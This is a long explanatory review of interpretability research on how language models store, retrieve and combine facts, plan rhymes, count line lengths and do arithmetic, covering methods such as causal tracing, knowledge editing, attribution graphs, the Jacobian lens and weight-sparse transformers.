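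The vector at the subject's last token accumulates associations with the subject. Geva and colleagues converted this vector into scores for vocabulary tokens at each layer. By layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the top tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "armor". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens for a subject also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. This share fell by about 88 per cent when the researchers cancelled the output of early MLP layers, and by less than 30 per cent when they cancelled attention layers. This overlap is a loose measure of factual knowledge, but the difference between the two interventions is large.

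In the last step, attention heads extract the answer. For 68 per cent of prompts, at least one attention layer's output to the final position promoted the model's answer above every other token. When this happened, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average at the subject's position, so the heads were selecting it from many associations rather than passing on the strongest one. The heads also store some of the knowledge. In 30 per cent of these extractions in GPT-2 XL, and 39 per cent in GPT-J, a head's weights linked the subject's tokens to the answer.

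*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes recall as the sum of several independent mechanisms, so the selection may not be a single operation. For example, given the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", heads that respond to the subject might add 2 to the logits of both "Italy" and "Rome", while heads that respond to "country" add 2 to both "Italy" and "France" (these numbers are invented). "Italy" then has the highest total, 4, although neither group of heads singled it out. A model that works like this doesn't need a separate entry for every combination of subject and relation.

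The roles of MLP and attention layers in factual recall also vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLP layers are important in GPT-style models, but finds that in models based on Qwen, an open family from Alibaba, factual associations are concentrated more in attention.

### Editing works where tracing finds little

If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, it should also show where to edit that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They traced each fact individually, edited it at various layers, and measured the increase in the new answer's probability as a share of the maximum possible increase.

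Tracing results were almost no help in predicting where an edit would succeed. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent. Many facts had their strongest traces in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but editing layers 4 to 9 still changed them.

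ROME scored above 96 per cent on average at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for causal tracing to explain. But this is probably not the only reason tracing explained so little, because Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success and other editing methods. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and forcing the model to give the right answer even when noise obscured the subject. The last task closely resembles causal tracing, yet tracing explained only about 3 per cent more of the variation than the choice of layer did.

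Hase and colleagues' explanation is that each layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. They conclude that tracing shows where a representation carries information, which is a different question from where to intervene. This weakens Meng's argument that successful edits confirm where facts are stored, because an edit may leave the old association in place and add a stronger one. Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with revealing the importance of the subject's last token.

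Later work suggests that a more specific account of the mechanism can improve editing. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo et al., 2024) compared edits to the MLP layers that look up a subject's attributes with edits to components chosen mainly for their effect on the output. Edits to the lookup layers held up better when the question's format changed, and made it harder to retrain the model to give the old answer. So location does seem to matter for changing the stored association and not just the answer to one prompt, whereas the studies by Meng and Hase mostly measured the answer.

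### An attempt to read the lookup table

None of these studies explains how the weights of an MLP layer turn a name into facts about a person. In a 2023 series of posts called *Fact Finding*, a team at Google DeepMind tried to work this out for one kind of fact, whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. They isolated five MLP layers from the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Given the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector, these layers identified the sport with 86 per cent accuracy.

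The network needs a non-linear step as well as the sum to recognize a person from a first and last name. Suppose a neuron meant to detect basketball players responds linearly to the two names. Its total response to "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" must then equal its total response to "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan", because both pairs contain the same four names. To avoid treating the last two as basketball players, the network has to respond to the combination of names, which a linear neuron can't do.

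The team first considered whether individual neurons detect a full name in one step and then output everything the model knows about that person. Three results counted against this idea. Cutting the connections between the five MLP layers reduced performance, so the layers were building on one another's work. The neurons that mattered for one fact about Michael Jordan were mostly not the ones that mattered for his other facts. And the neurons that most directly affected the answer did only part of the combining themselves. The team measured this with the quantity

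$$E(\text{both names}) - E(\text{first only}) - E(\text{surname only}) + E(\text{neither})$$

where $E$ is a neuron's average activation. A neuron that just adds its inputs scores 0, while one that responds only to the full name scores above 0. In the median case, only about 23 per cent of a neuron's score came from its own activation function, and the rest was already present in its input.

Their second idea was that early layers scramble each name into a nearly unique code and later layers look up that code. If the code had no relation to sport, a probe trained to predict the athlete's sport would perform at chance until the lookup began. Instead, the probe's accuracy improved fairly smoothly across layers, with a larger rise between layers 4 and 5. The early layers also responded more strongly to known athletes than to unfamiliar combinations of names, which pure scrambling wouldn't do.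 The team thinks a weaker version of the idea may be partly right but found it very hard to test.

One neuron was fairly easy to interpret and usually responded more to baseball players than to other athletes. Removing it raised the loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But it was also active on unrelated text, such as the word "External" in "External links".

The team stopped after six or seven person-months of work. They think the task may have no structure to find. An algorithm for addition has intermediate steps, but nothing about the name "Tim Duncan" implies basketball, so training can spread the association over thousands of neurons in any arrangement that works. They recommend treating these layers as a black box and studying the representations the layers produce. That seems reasonable, although 1,500 athletes are few compared with the roughly 50,000 neurons in the five layers,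 and other arrangements of the same facts may be easier to interpret.

If each fact needs its own storage, larger models should hold more facts. Gan and colleagues cite a study finding that the number of facts a model can store grows in proportion to its size.

### How models learn facts

The order in which a model's parts form during training helps to distinguish the procedure for retrieving facts from the facts themselves. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) trained small models on biographies of invented people and found three phases of learning. The models first learned general statistics, such as which birthplaces are common. Their performance then plateaued, and they learned facts about individuals only after that.

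During the plateau, the attention circuit that supports recall was forming. This fits the steps that Geva and colleagues describe, because an association stored at a person's name can't improve predictions until attention carries it to the position where the model makes its prediction. Once that route exists, the model can use it to retrieve facts about every further person, though it still has to memorise those facts.

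The plateau was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others. This resembles Reddy's finding that a network memorises common classes quickly when class frequencies are unequal. Adding people later by fine-tuning was difficult because it quickly damaged what the model had stored about the original people. The models began to make confident false statements about people absent from their training data at about the same time as they acquired real knowledge. A retrieval procedure that works for any name will also return something for an unfamiliar one.

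### Wording and direction

A model may store a fact but be able to recall it only in its original wording. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1* (2023), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li pretrained models on invented biographies, taught them to answer questions about some of the people, and tested them on the rest. When each biography had appeared in only one wording, the models could reproduce it but mostly failed to answer questions about it. When training included several wordings of each biography, with the sentences in different orders, the models answered most questions correctly.

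Probes suggested that the difference arose from how the models stored the biographies, which both had memorised. The model trained on varied wordings stored a person's attributes so that they were available at the name itself, where later heads can extract them for any question. In the model trained on a single wording, an attribute often became readable only after the words that preceded it in the biography, so a general retrieval procedure could not use it.

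Training a model on varied wordings of a fact doesn't enable it to recall the fact in reverse. In *The Reversal Curse*, Lukas Berglund and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on statements of the form "A is B" about invented people, and the models could not name A when given B. GPT-4 named a real celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but named the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time when given the parent. The key-value account predicts this asymmetry, because the key comes from the subject's name and training on "A is B" doesn't create a key for B. Meng and colleagues likewise note that changing a fact in both directions takes two edits. The models in Berglund's study could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt, so they had the logical rule but couldn't apply it to facts stored in their weights.

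### Two facts without written steps

To name the mother of the singer of "Superstition", a model needs to recall that Stevie Wonder sang it and who his mother is. It has to complete both lookups in one forward pass unless it first writes "Stevie Wonder", which lets it start the second lookup from the bottom layer with the name as input.

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Sohee Yang and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of the unwritten intermediate answer in Llama 2 models. They found substantial evidence that the models internally recalled the singer, but weaker evidence that they then used this to find his mother. Larger models were better at the first step but not clearly better at the second.

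In *Hopping Too Late*, Eden Biran and colleagues (2024) suggest that the model often finds the intermediate answer too late. If "Stevie Wonder" becomes available only in the upper half of the network, the layers that store facts about him may already have run. To test this, they copied a vector from a later layer into an earlier one and let the model continue from there. In up to 66 per cent of cases that the model had got wrong, at least one insertion produced the right answer. They tried many pairs of layers, which gave many chances of success, so the figure probably overstates how often lateness alone causes the failure. The explanation is consistent with results from the small transformers that learned to combine invented facts by grokking, which could use a second fact only if they had stored it in the upper layers.

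Success also depends on the kind of fact. In a later study, Yang and colleagues removed questions that a model might answer from a direct association between the first and last items. When the best models knew both facts, they combined them about 80 per cent of the time if the intermediate answer was a country, but only about 5 per cent of the time if it was a year. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans (2025) fine-tuned models on invented facts. The models couldn't combine two such facts from separate documents without writing out the steps, but they could combine an invented fact with one they already knew from pretraining. These results show that a model can reliably retrieve single facts and still fail to combine them, though the models tested were released by 2024 and current ones may do better.

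### Storage that reflects unstated relations

Shahriar Noroozizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, found cases where a model's memory contains more than the training data states. A key-value memory, which holds each association separately, would be expected to contain only what the data states. They trained models to memorise the individual links of a large graph in which many paths lead outwards from one central point. The models then had to find the route from the centre to a given endpoint, including endpoints whose routes had not appeared in training.

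The models succeeded at this task. Their embeddings had placed points on the same path close together, even points that had never occurred together in a training example, so the models could choose the first step by comparing positions. Storing each link separately would have made the task very hard, because the model would have had to follow the whole chain before choosing the first step. The researchers can't fully explain why training places these points close together when separate storage would fit the data just as well.

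If facts share a geometry, changing one may disturb others. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) reports this in a two-layer model trained on a structured set of invented facts. Edits with ROME and similar methods distorted the representations of entities they were not meant to change, and the model then did worse at recalling and inferring other facts. In both studies, the facts came from an artificial structure with regularities that the embeddings could capture. Athletes' names and sports have very little such structure, while the locations of cities have a good deal, so a single model may well store different kinds of facts in different ways.

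## Traces through approximating models: computation in larger and deployed systems

Most of the interventions so far removed or replaced a whole component, such as an attention head or an MLP layer. In a large model, each of these components does many unrelated things, so researchers need smaller parts to follow a single computation. Individual neurons are smaller, but many of them also respond to unrelated things, like the neuron that was active on both baseball players and "External links".

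### Superposition and sparse features

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the vector space instead of its own neuron. For example, a model can represent three features in a vector with two entries by placing their directions 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the vector with that feature's direction.

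If only the first feature is active, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative values to zero gives the right answer. If the first two are active together, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features come out at half strength. The arrangement works as long as few features are active at once, which is plausible for language because any one sentence involves very little of what a model has learned. But the first entry now depends on all three features, so it reveals little on its own.

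A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to recover such directions. It rebuilds one of the model's internal vectors as a sum of a few directions from a very large learned set. Researchers then label each direction by reading the texts that activate it most. They found the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet this way.

A sparse autoencoder describes what a vector contains but not how the model computed it. A transcoder reads the input of an MLP layer and learns to reproduce its output, so its features can stand in for the layer's neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

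$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell\big), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream, $a^\ell$ holds the feature activations, and $\hat y^\ell$ is the estimate of the MLP output $y^\ell$. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises

$$\sum_\ell \lVert \hat y^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell,i} \tanh\big(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell\rVert\, a_i^\ell\big)$$

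The first sum penalises errors and the second penalises active features. Because tanh levels off at 1, a very active feature adds little more to the second sum than a moderately active one, so the penalty mainly limits how many features are active.

### Building an attribution graph

A replacement model uses transcoder features in place of every MLP layer. Ameisen and colleagues tested replacements for an 18-layer model, leaving out tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with more than 80 per cent confidence. The best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only 50 per cent of prompts. Small errors in early layers grow as later layers build on them.

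To study one prompt, the researchers therefore add an error term to the replacement model at each layer and position to make up the difference from the original model. They also freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The corrected model's output then matches the original's exactly, but this match is not evidence for the explanation because the error terms guarantee it.

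With these parts frozen, features affect one another linearly. If source feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and its total weight onto target feature $t$ is $w_{s\to t}$, it contributes $a_s w_{s\to t}$, and the input to $t$ is the sum of these contributions. As an invented example, suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 onto a feature that promotes "Austin", so it contributes 2. If "capital" features add 3 and "Dallas" adds 1 directly, the total is 6, a third of which came through "Texas".

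An attribution graph has features, input tokens, error terms and output logits as its nodes, and these contributions as its edges. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues remove those with little influence on the output, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and lowers the explained share of behaviour by 20 per cent. Hundreds of nodes usually remain, and the researchers group those with similar meanings by hand.

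The error terms have no inputs in the graph, so the method cannot trace where they came from. Because the attention weights are frozen, the graph shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did. A replacement model may also reach the right output through a different computation from the original model's.

The researchers therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it on the original model, for example by suppressing a group of features and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Some of the agreement is automatic because the procedure holds layers before a chosen point at preset values, so changes in the model's output are better evidence.

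### Two facts in one forward pass

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method, with 30 million features, to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter and, they say, capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The cases can show that a mechanism exists, but not how often the model uses it.

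For example, the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph has a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". It also has a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, the model produced something other than a capital. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

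If the model had stored "Austin" only as the answer to the whole question, replacing Texas with another state at the intermediate step would not have produced that state's capital. The model looks up the two facts separately, but combines them by a procedure that also works with a different state. The direct path suggests that a stored shortcut operates alongside this procedure. Replacing Texas with something other than a US state sometimes took a stronger intervention, so the procedure may not work equally well for every kind of place.

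### Rhymes chosen before the line

When Claude 3.5 Haiku followed "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the first word of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model, which produces one token at a time, to improvise the second line and look for a rhyme only at the end.

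Suppressing these features and adding one for "green" changed the likely last word only when the researchers did so at the line break. The planned word also influenced the words leading up to it. The "rabbit" features helped promote "like", and suppressing them made the model write a transition that suited "habit" instead. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word, "rabbit" or "green", 70 per cent of the time.

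This is hard to explain as recall of a memorised couplet, because the model wrote new lines ending in a word the researchers had chosen. The rhymes probably depend on stored knowledge of how words sound. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model does not always plan its rhymes, or the transcoder lacks features for some planned words.

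### One operation in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found features for the operation (antonym), the word it applies to (small) and the output language, which suggests that the model doesn't simply store the answer separately in each language.

The researchers changed the operation, the word it applied to, and the language separately. Replacing the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt made the model give a synonym in each prompt's language, though this took six times the features' normal activation. Replacing the features for small size with features for heat, also from an English prompt, made it give the opposite of "hot" in each language. Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

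The model must have stored which words are opposites, but these results suggest that it does not store them separately for each language. Of 27 features the researchers classed as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, though only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three pruned graphs. Translations of paragraphs on many topics shared more active features in the middle layers than in the first and last ones, and the overlap was greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. English still had a special status, since many of the shared features had stronger direct links to English words than to words in other languages.

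The graph does not explain an important step, which is how the antonym features lead to "large". They seem to do this by changing where attention heads attend, which the method leaves out. Some of the model's other circuits rely more clearly on lookup. For example, the circuit for two-digit addition uses a memorised table of final digits.

### Counting characters on a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traced how the same model breaks lines in fixed-width text. Suppose earlier lines imply a limit of 50 characters and the current line has 42. Adding " tin" brings it to 46, which fits, but " aluminum" brings it to 51, so the model should start a new line. The model receives only tokens, so it has to compute the lengths itself. By the third line of a text, it broke lines correctly at every width tested, from 15 to 150 characters.

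The researchers first found ten features that respond to position in the line, each over a range such as 35 to 55 characters. They then averaged the residual stream over many texts for each character count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of their variation. Such a curve makes nearby counts easier to tell apart than a straight line would, and it needs fewer dimensions than giving every count its own.

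A linear probe predicted the count very well ($R^2$ of 0.985), but this does not show that the model stores the count along a straight line. Gurnee and colleagues had started with probes and patching and made little progress, because they were looking for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly.

To find how much room is left, attention heads compare the curve for the current count with a similar one for the line width. Their query and key matrices rotate one curve so that it lines up with the other at a fixed offset. A circle gives a simplified picture. Put 150 numbers around it, 2.4 degrees apart, and let a head with offset $d$ compute

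$$\text{score} = \cos\big(2.4^\circ \times (\text{width} - \text{count} - d)\big)$$

With a width of 50 and a count of 42, a head with an offset of 8 scores 1, while one with an offset of 20 scores 0.88. Several heads with different offsets together estimate the number of characters remaining. The model represents this estimate and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from those that do not.

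Removing the six-dimensional space for the count hurt the model's predictions much more when the next token was a line break than otherwise. Replacing the average vector for the true count with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line. The researchers used their account of the heads to find character sequences that disrupt the counting. These results are strong evidence of computation, and the mechanism resembles the rotations that small transformers learn for modular addition.

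It is less clear how widely models use such curves. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (Sinii and Balagansky, 2026) repeated the line-breaking test on open models, including Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia, and found that size alone does not determine performance. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar) tested four other ordered quantities, such as bracket depth and indentation, in three open models. It found simple curves only for quantities that a model can compute locally from token identity. Quantities that require combining information across positions or extracting meaning had more complicated or incoherent representations.

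### The Jacobian lens

Attribution graphs require a large transcoder and a new analysis for each prompt. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, uses a simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, to read intermediate results. The lens estimates which words an internal vector makes a model more likely to produce, now or later in the text.

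A Jacobian is a table of how much each entry of one vector changes when one slightly changes each entry of another. The researchers compute it from the residual stream $h$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ to the final layer at the same or a later position $t'$, then average over positions and a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

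The older logit lens applies the unembedding matrix $W_U$ directly to intermediate activations, which amounts to leaving out $J_\ell$. The averaged matrix $J_\ell$ corrects for changes in representations between layers, and averaging removes effects specific to one prompt.

The lens gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The paper uses the term J-space for the set of vectors that can be built from a small number of these directions, usually up to 25. The J-space component never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the residual stream. The paper's title refers to a theory of human consciousness in which many brain processes share a small workspace, but the experiments only test what the J-space does and don't test whether the model has experiences.

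Most of the experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the activation vector in the model's middle layers had a strong "spider" component, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the vector and left the rest unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the expected new answer in 70 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

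Swapping the animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answers, so the model seems to work out the animal first and use it to find the number. If the "spider" direction already contained some "8", both swaps should work at the same depth. This supports the conclusion from the Dallas prompt with a different method and newer models. The lens also revealed a planned rhyme, and replacing "fight" with "light" changed the wording before it, so that "coming fight" became "morning light".

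Another test applied the same swap to different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" made the model give China's capital, language and continent, which suggests several lookups use the country as an interchangeable input. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap worked 76 times, and 101 times when its strength was doubled. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words, which the lens detected only weakly even before the swap.

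The paper also reports tasks that do not depend on the J-space. In the table below, the researchers swapped either the language of a passage or the length of its lines:

| Swap | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish to French | Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Spanish to French | Name a famous author in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Spanish to French | Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
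| Forties to sixties | Give the line length | 46 | 65 |
| Forties to sixties | Give the first letter of the length | F | S |
| Forties to sixties | Continue with the same line breaks | Correct width | Same width |

The last row fits the line-breaking study, since the model can track the character count on a curve without representing it as a word. Counting for line breaks is a computation that works without the J-space, so whether a task needs the J-space does not depend only on whether it involves computation or lookup.

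Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each position, over a wide band of layers, had a similarly mixed effect. Accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, barely changed. Scores on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, fell sharply, although it too mostly requires recall. One difference is that MMLU supplies the possible answers. Accuracy on school maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because it could then read intermediate results from its own text.

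The lens covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in an October note in *Circuits Updates*, attribute part of the noise to token positions with unreliable gradients. Their J++ lens groups similar activations, computes a Jacobian for each group and learns weights that mostly discard the bad groups. They report that it finds intermediate results more reliably, but describe the work as preliminary. Some of the failed swaps may therefore reflect a poor lens rather than a different mechanism in the model.

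### Models built to be readable

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, avoid the need for an approximating model by training transformers that are easier to interpret. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections and the model is less able to spread a concept over many neurons.

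The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15, or a probability of about 86 per cent for the right token, while they held everything outside the circuit at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance.

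The circuit for quotes has 12 nodes and 9 connections. The first MLP layer computes two values. One marks any opening quote, and the other is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first value to find the quote and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines which closing quote the model predicts. Gao and colleagues could write out the whole computation, which nobody has done for a comparable behaviour in Claude. A rougher analysis of a third task, tracking a variable's type, found two heads arranged like an induction circuit. The first head marks a value with the variable's name, and the second uses the name to find the value again.

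Their circuit for nested lists shows that a model can compute an answer by an incorrect rule. The model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and writes two closing brackets instead of one if the average is high enough. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 40 tokens they give only 0.05, less than the 0.1 from one bracket in 10 tokens. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would treat long nested lists as flat, and it did. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment made it treat a flat list as nested. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so they may use a similar average.

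*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Making a model sparser while keeping its total number of parameters fixed gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They also manually examined three circuits, which they chose because they seemed simple, and each took about a day.

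To study existing models, researchers trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps between the two models' internal vectors. When they changed the sparse model's internal representation of quote type and mapped that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other type of quote. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These are early results from a four-layer dense model.

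## Arithmetic and Othello: a general rule or many special cases

Web text contains both the general rule for addition taught in school and many worked sums. Researchers have given different accounts of how pretrained models add small numbers. In one, many neurons each apply a narrow pattern. In another, the model places numbers on a curve and rotates them. In a third, the model works out the rough size and the last digit of the sum separately. All three accounts concern models released by 2024 that answer in a single pass, without writing out steps.

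### Neurons with narrow patterns

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and two Llama 3 models on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position, where MLP layers in the upper half of the network compute the answer. This circuit kept 96 per cent of the model's performance, measured by the logit of the right answer, when everything outside it was held at its average value. About 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each of the upper layers were enough for the computation.

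Many of these neurons follow a simple pattern. One is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to an even first number, particular digits, or a result that leaves a certain remainder when divided by a given number. Nikankin and colleagues counted a neuron as following a rule if the rule fitted at least 60 per cent of the prompts that activated the neuron most strongly. By this standard, 91 per cent of the 3,200 top neurons for each operator followed at least one rule. They call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics", in which each neuron slightly raises the logit of the right answer and the combined increase makes that answer the model's output.

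The researchers drew up the list of rules after looking at the neurons, and a 60 per cent match is a lenient standard. But they also used the labels to predict which sums an ablation would affect. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the sums it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and had less effect on other sums. Removing neurons for all the rules that fitted a given prompt lowered accuracy far more. In Pythia, removing 25 such neurons per layer was enough to bring it close to zero.

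Llama 3 8B answered 97 per cent of additions correctly with numbers up to 300, but only 84 per cent of multiplications. Slightly more neurons matched the problems it got wrong than the ones it got right, so the errors don't seem to come from having too few rules. Together, though, those neurons raised the right answer's score a little less.

In Pythia's checkpoints, the final set of rules built up steadily, with no sign of the switch from an earlier method that occurs in grokking. However, the analysis starts at step 23,000, when the model could already do arithmetic well, so it could have missed an earlier switch.

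### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. The vector at a number $a$ closely fits a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with four circles:

$$\mathrm{helix}(a) = C\,\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \ldots\Big]^\top, \qquad T = 2,\ 5,\ 10,\ 100$$

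Here $C$ is a matrix fitted to the model's vectors. The line records a number's rough size, the circle with period 10 its last digit, and the circle with period 2 whether it is even.

To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, they ran it on a sum with a different first number and patched in the helix for the original number. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for patching in the full original vector. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the formula is not flexible enough to fit any arbitrary pattern. The helix worked less well on some other tasks. For multiplying by 1.5, a generic compression to the same number of dimensions preserved more of the effect, so the vectors probably have structure that the helix doesn't capture.

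In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 carry both helices to the final position. MLP layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark identify this as the clock algorithm that small transformers learn for modular addition. About 1 per cent of the neurons were enough to complete 80 per cent of the prompts. When they replaced the inputs to these neurons with fitted waves in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, the model kept about 75 per cent of the performance it had with the real inputs.

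The researchers could not isolate the step that combines two helices into one. In Llama, the helix for the sum accounted for less of the effect than in the other two models, and they think Llama probably uses additional methods.

GPT-J got 19.5 per cent of the sums wrong, and 74 per cent of its wrong numerical answers were off by exactly 10. Answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more, which is evidence against a failure to carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark trace the errors to the final step, from helix to logits. Suppose each circle adds $\cos(2\pi(a+b-c)/T)$ to the score of a candidate $c$, with equal weights. For 36 + 59, the right answer, 95, scores 4. The highest-scoring wrong answers nearby are 85 and 105, with 3.81, while 94 and 96 score only 1.12. The circles give 95 and 195 the same score, so the straight line has to distinguish them.

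### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues traced this sum with an attribution graph. Features for the approximate size of the two numbers activate a feature for "near 36 plus near 60", which activates another for "the sum is near 92". In parallel, features for the last digits activate a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", which activates another for "the sum ends in 5". The two paths combine to give 95.

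Suppose "near 92" allows every number from 88 to 97. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so only 95 satisfies both conditions. If the rough path allowed 83 to 102, 85 would also fit, and the model might be wrong by exactly ten. We would therefore expect GPT-J's typical error under either account.

More rules make the result more robust. In this invented example, each of four rules adds 1 to the logit of every number that satisfies it:

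| Candidate | From 88 to 97 | From 93 to 102 | Odd | Multiple of 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 93 and 97 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 90 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 85 and 105 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

No rule mentions 95, yet it has the highest total. It would still have the highest total without any one of the first three rules, but would tie with 93 and 97 without the last. Such redundancy would explain why Nikankin and colleagues usually did only moderate damage when they removed a single rule.

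The last-digit path includes a lookup table. The model has to store the result for each of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, but it can use those entries for all 10,000 sums. It needs this intermediate step for the same reason as with athletes' names. A feature that is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it can't recognise a sum directly.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the paths by setting features to the negative of their normal values. When they did this to "ends in 6", the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. When they did it to "ends in 9", the model answered 91 rather than the 92 expected from 6 + 6, so the graph doesn't predict every detail.

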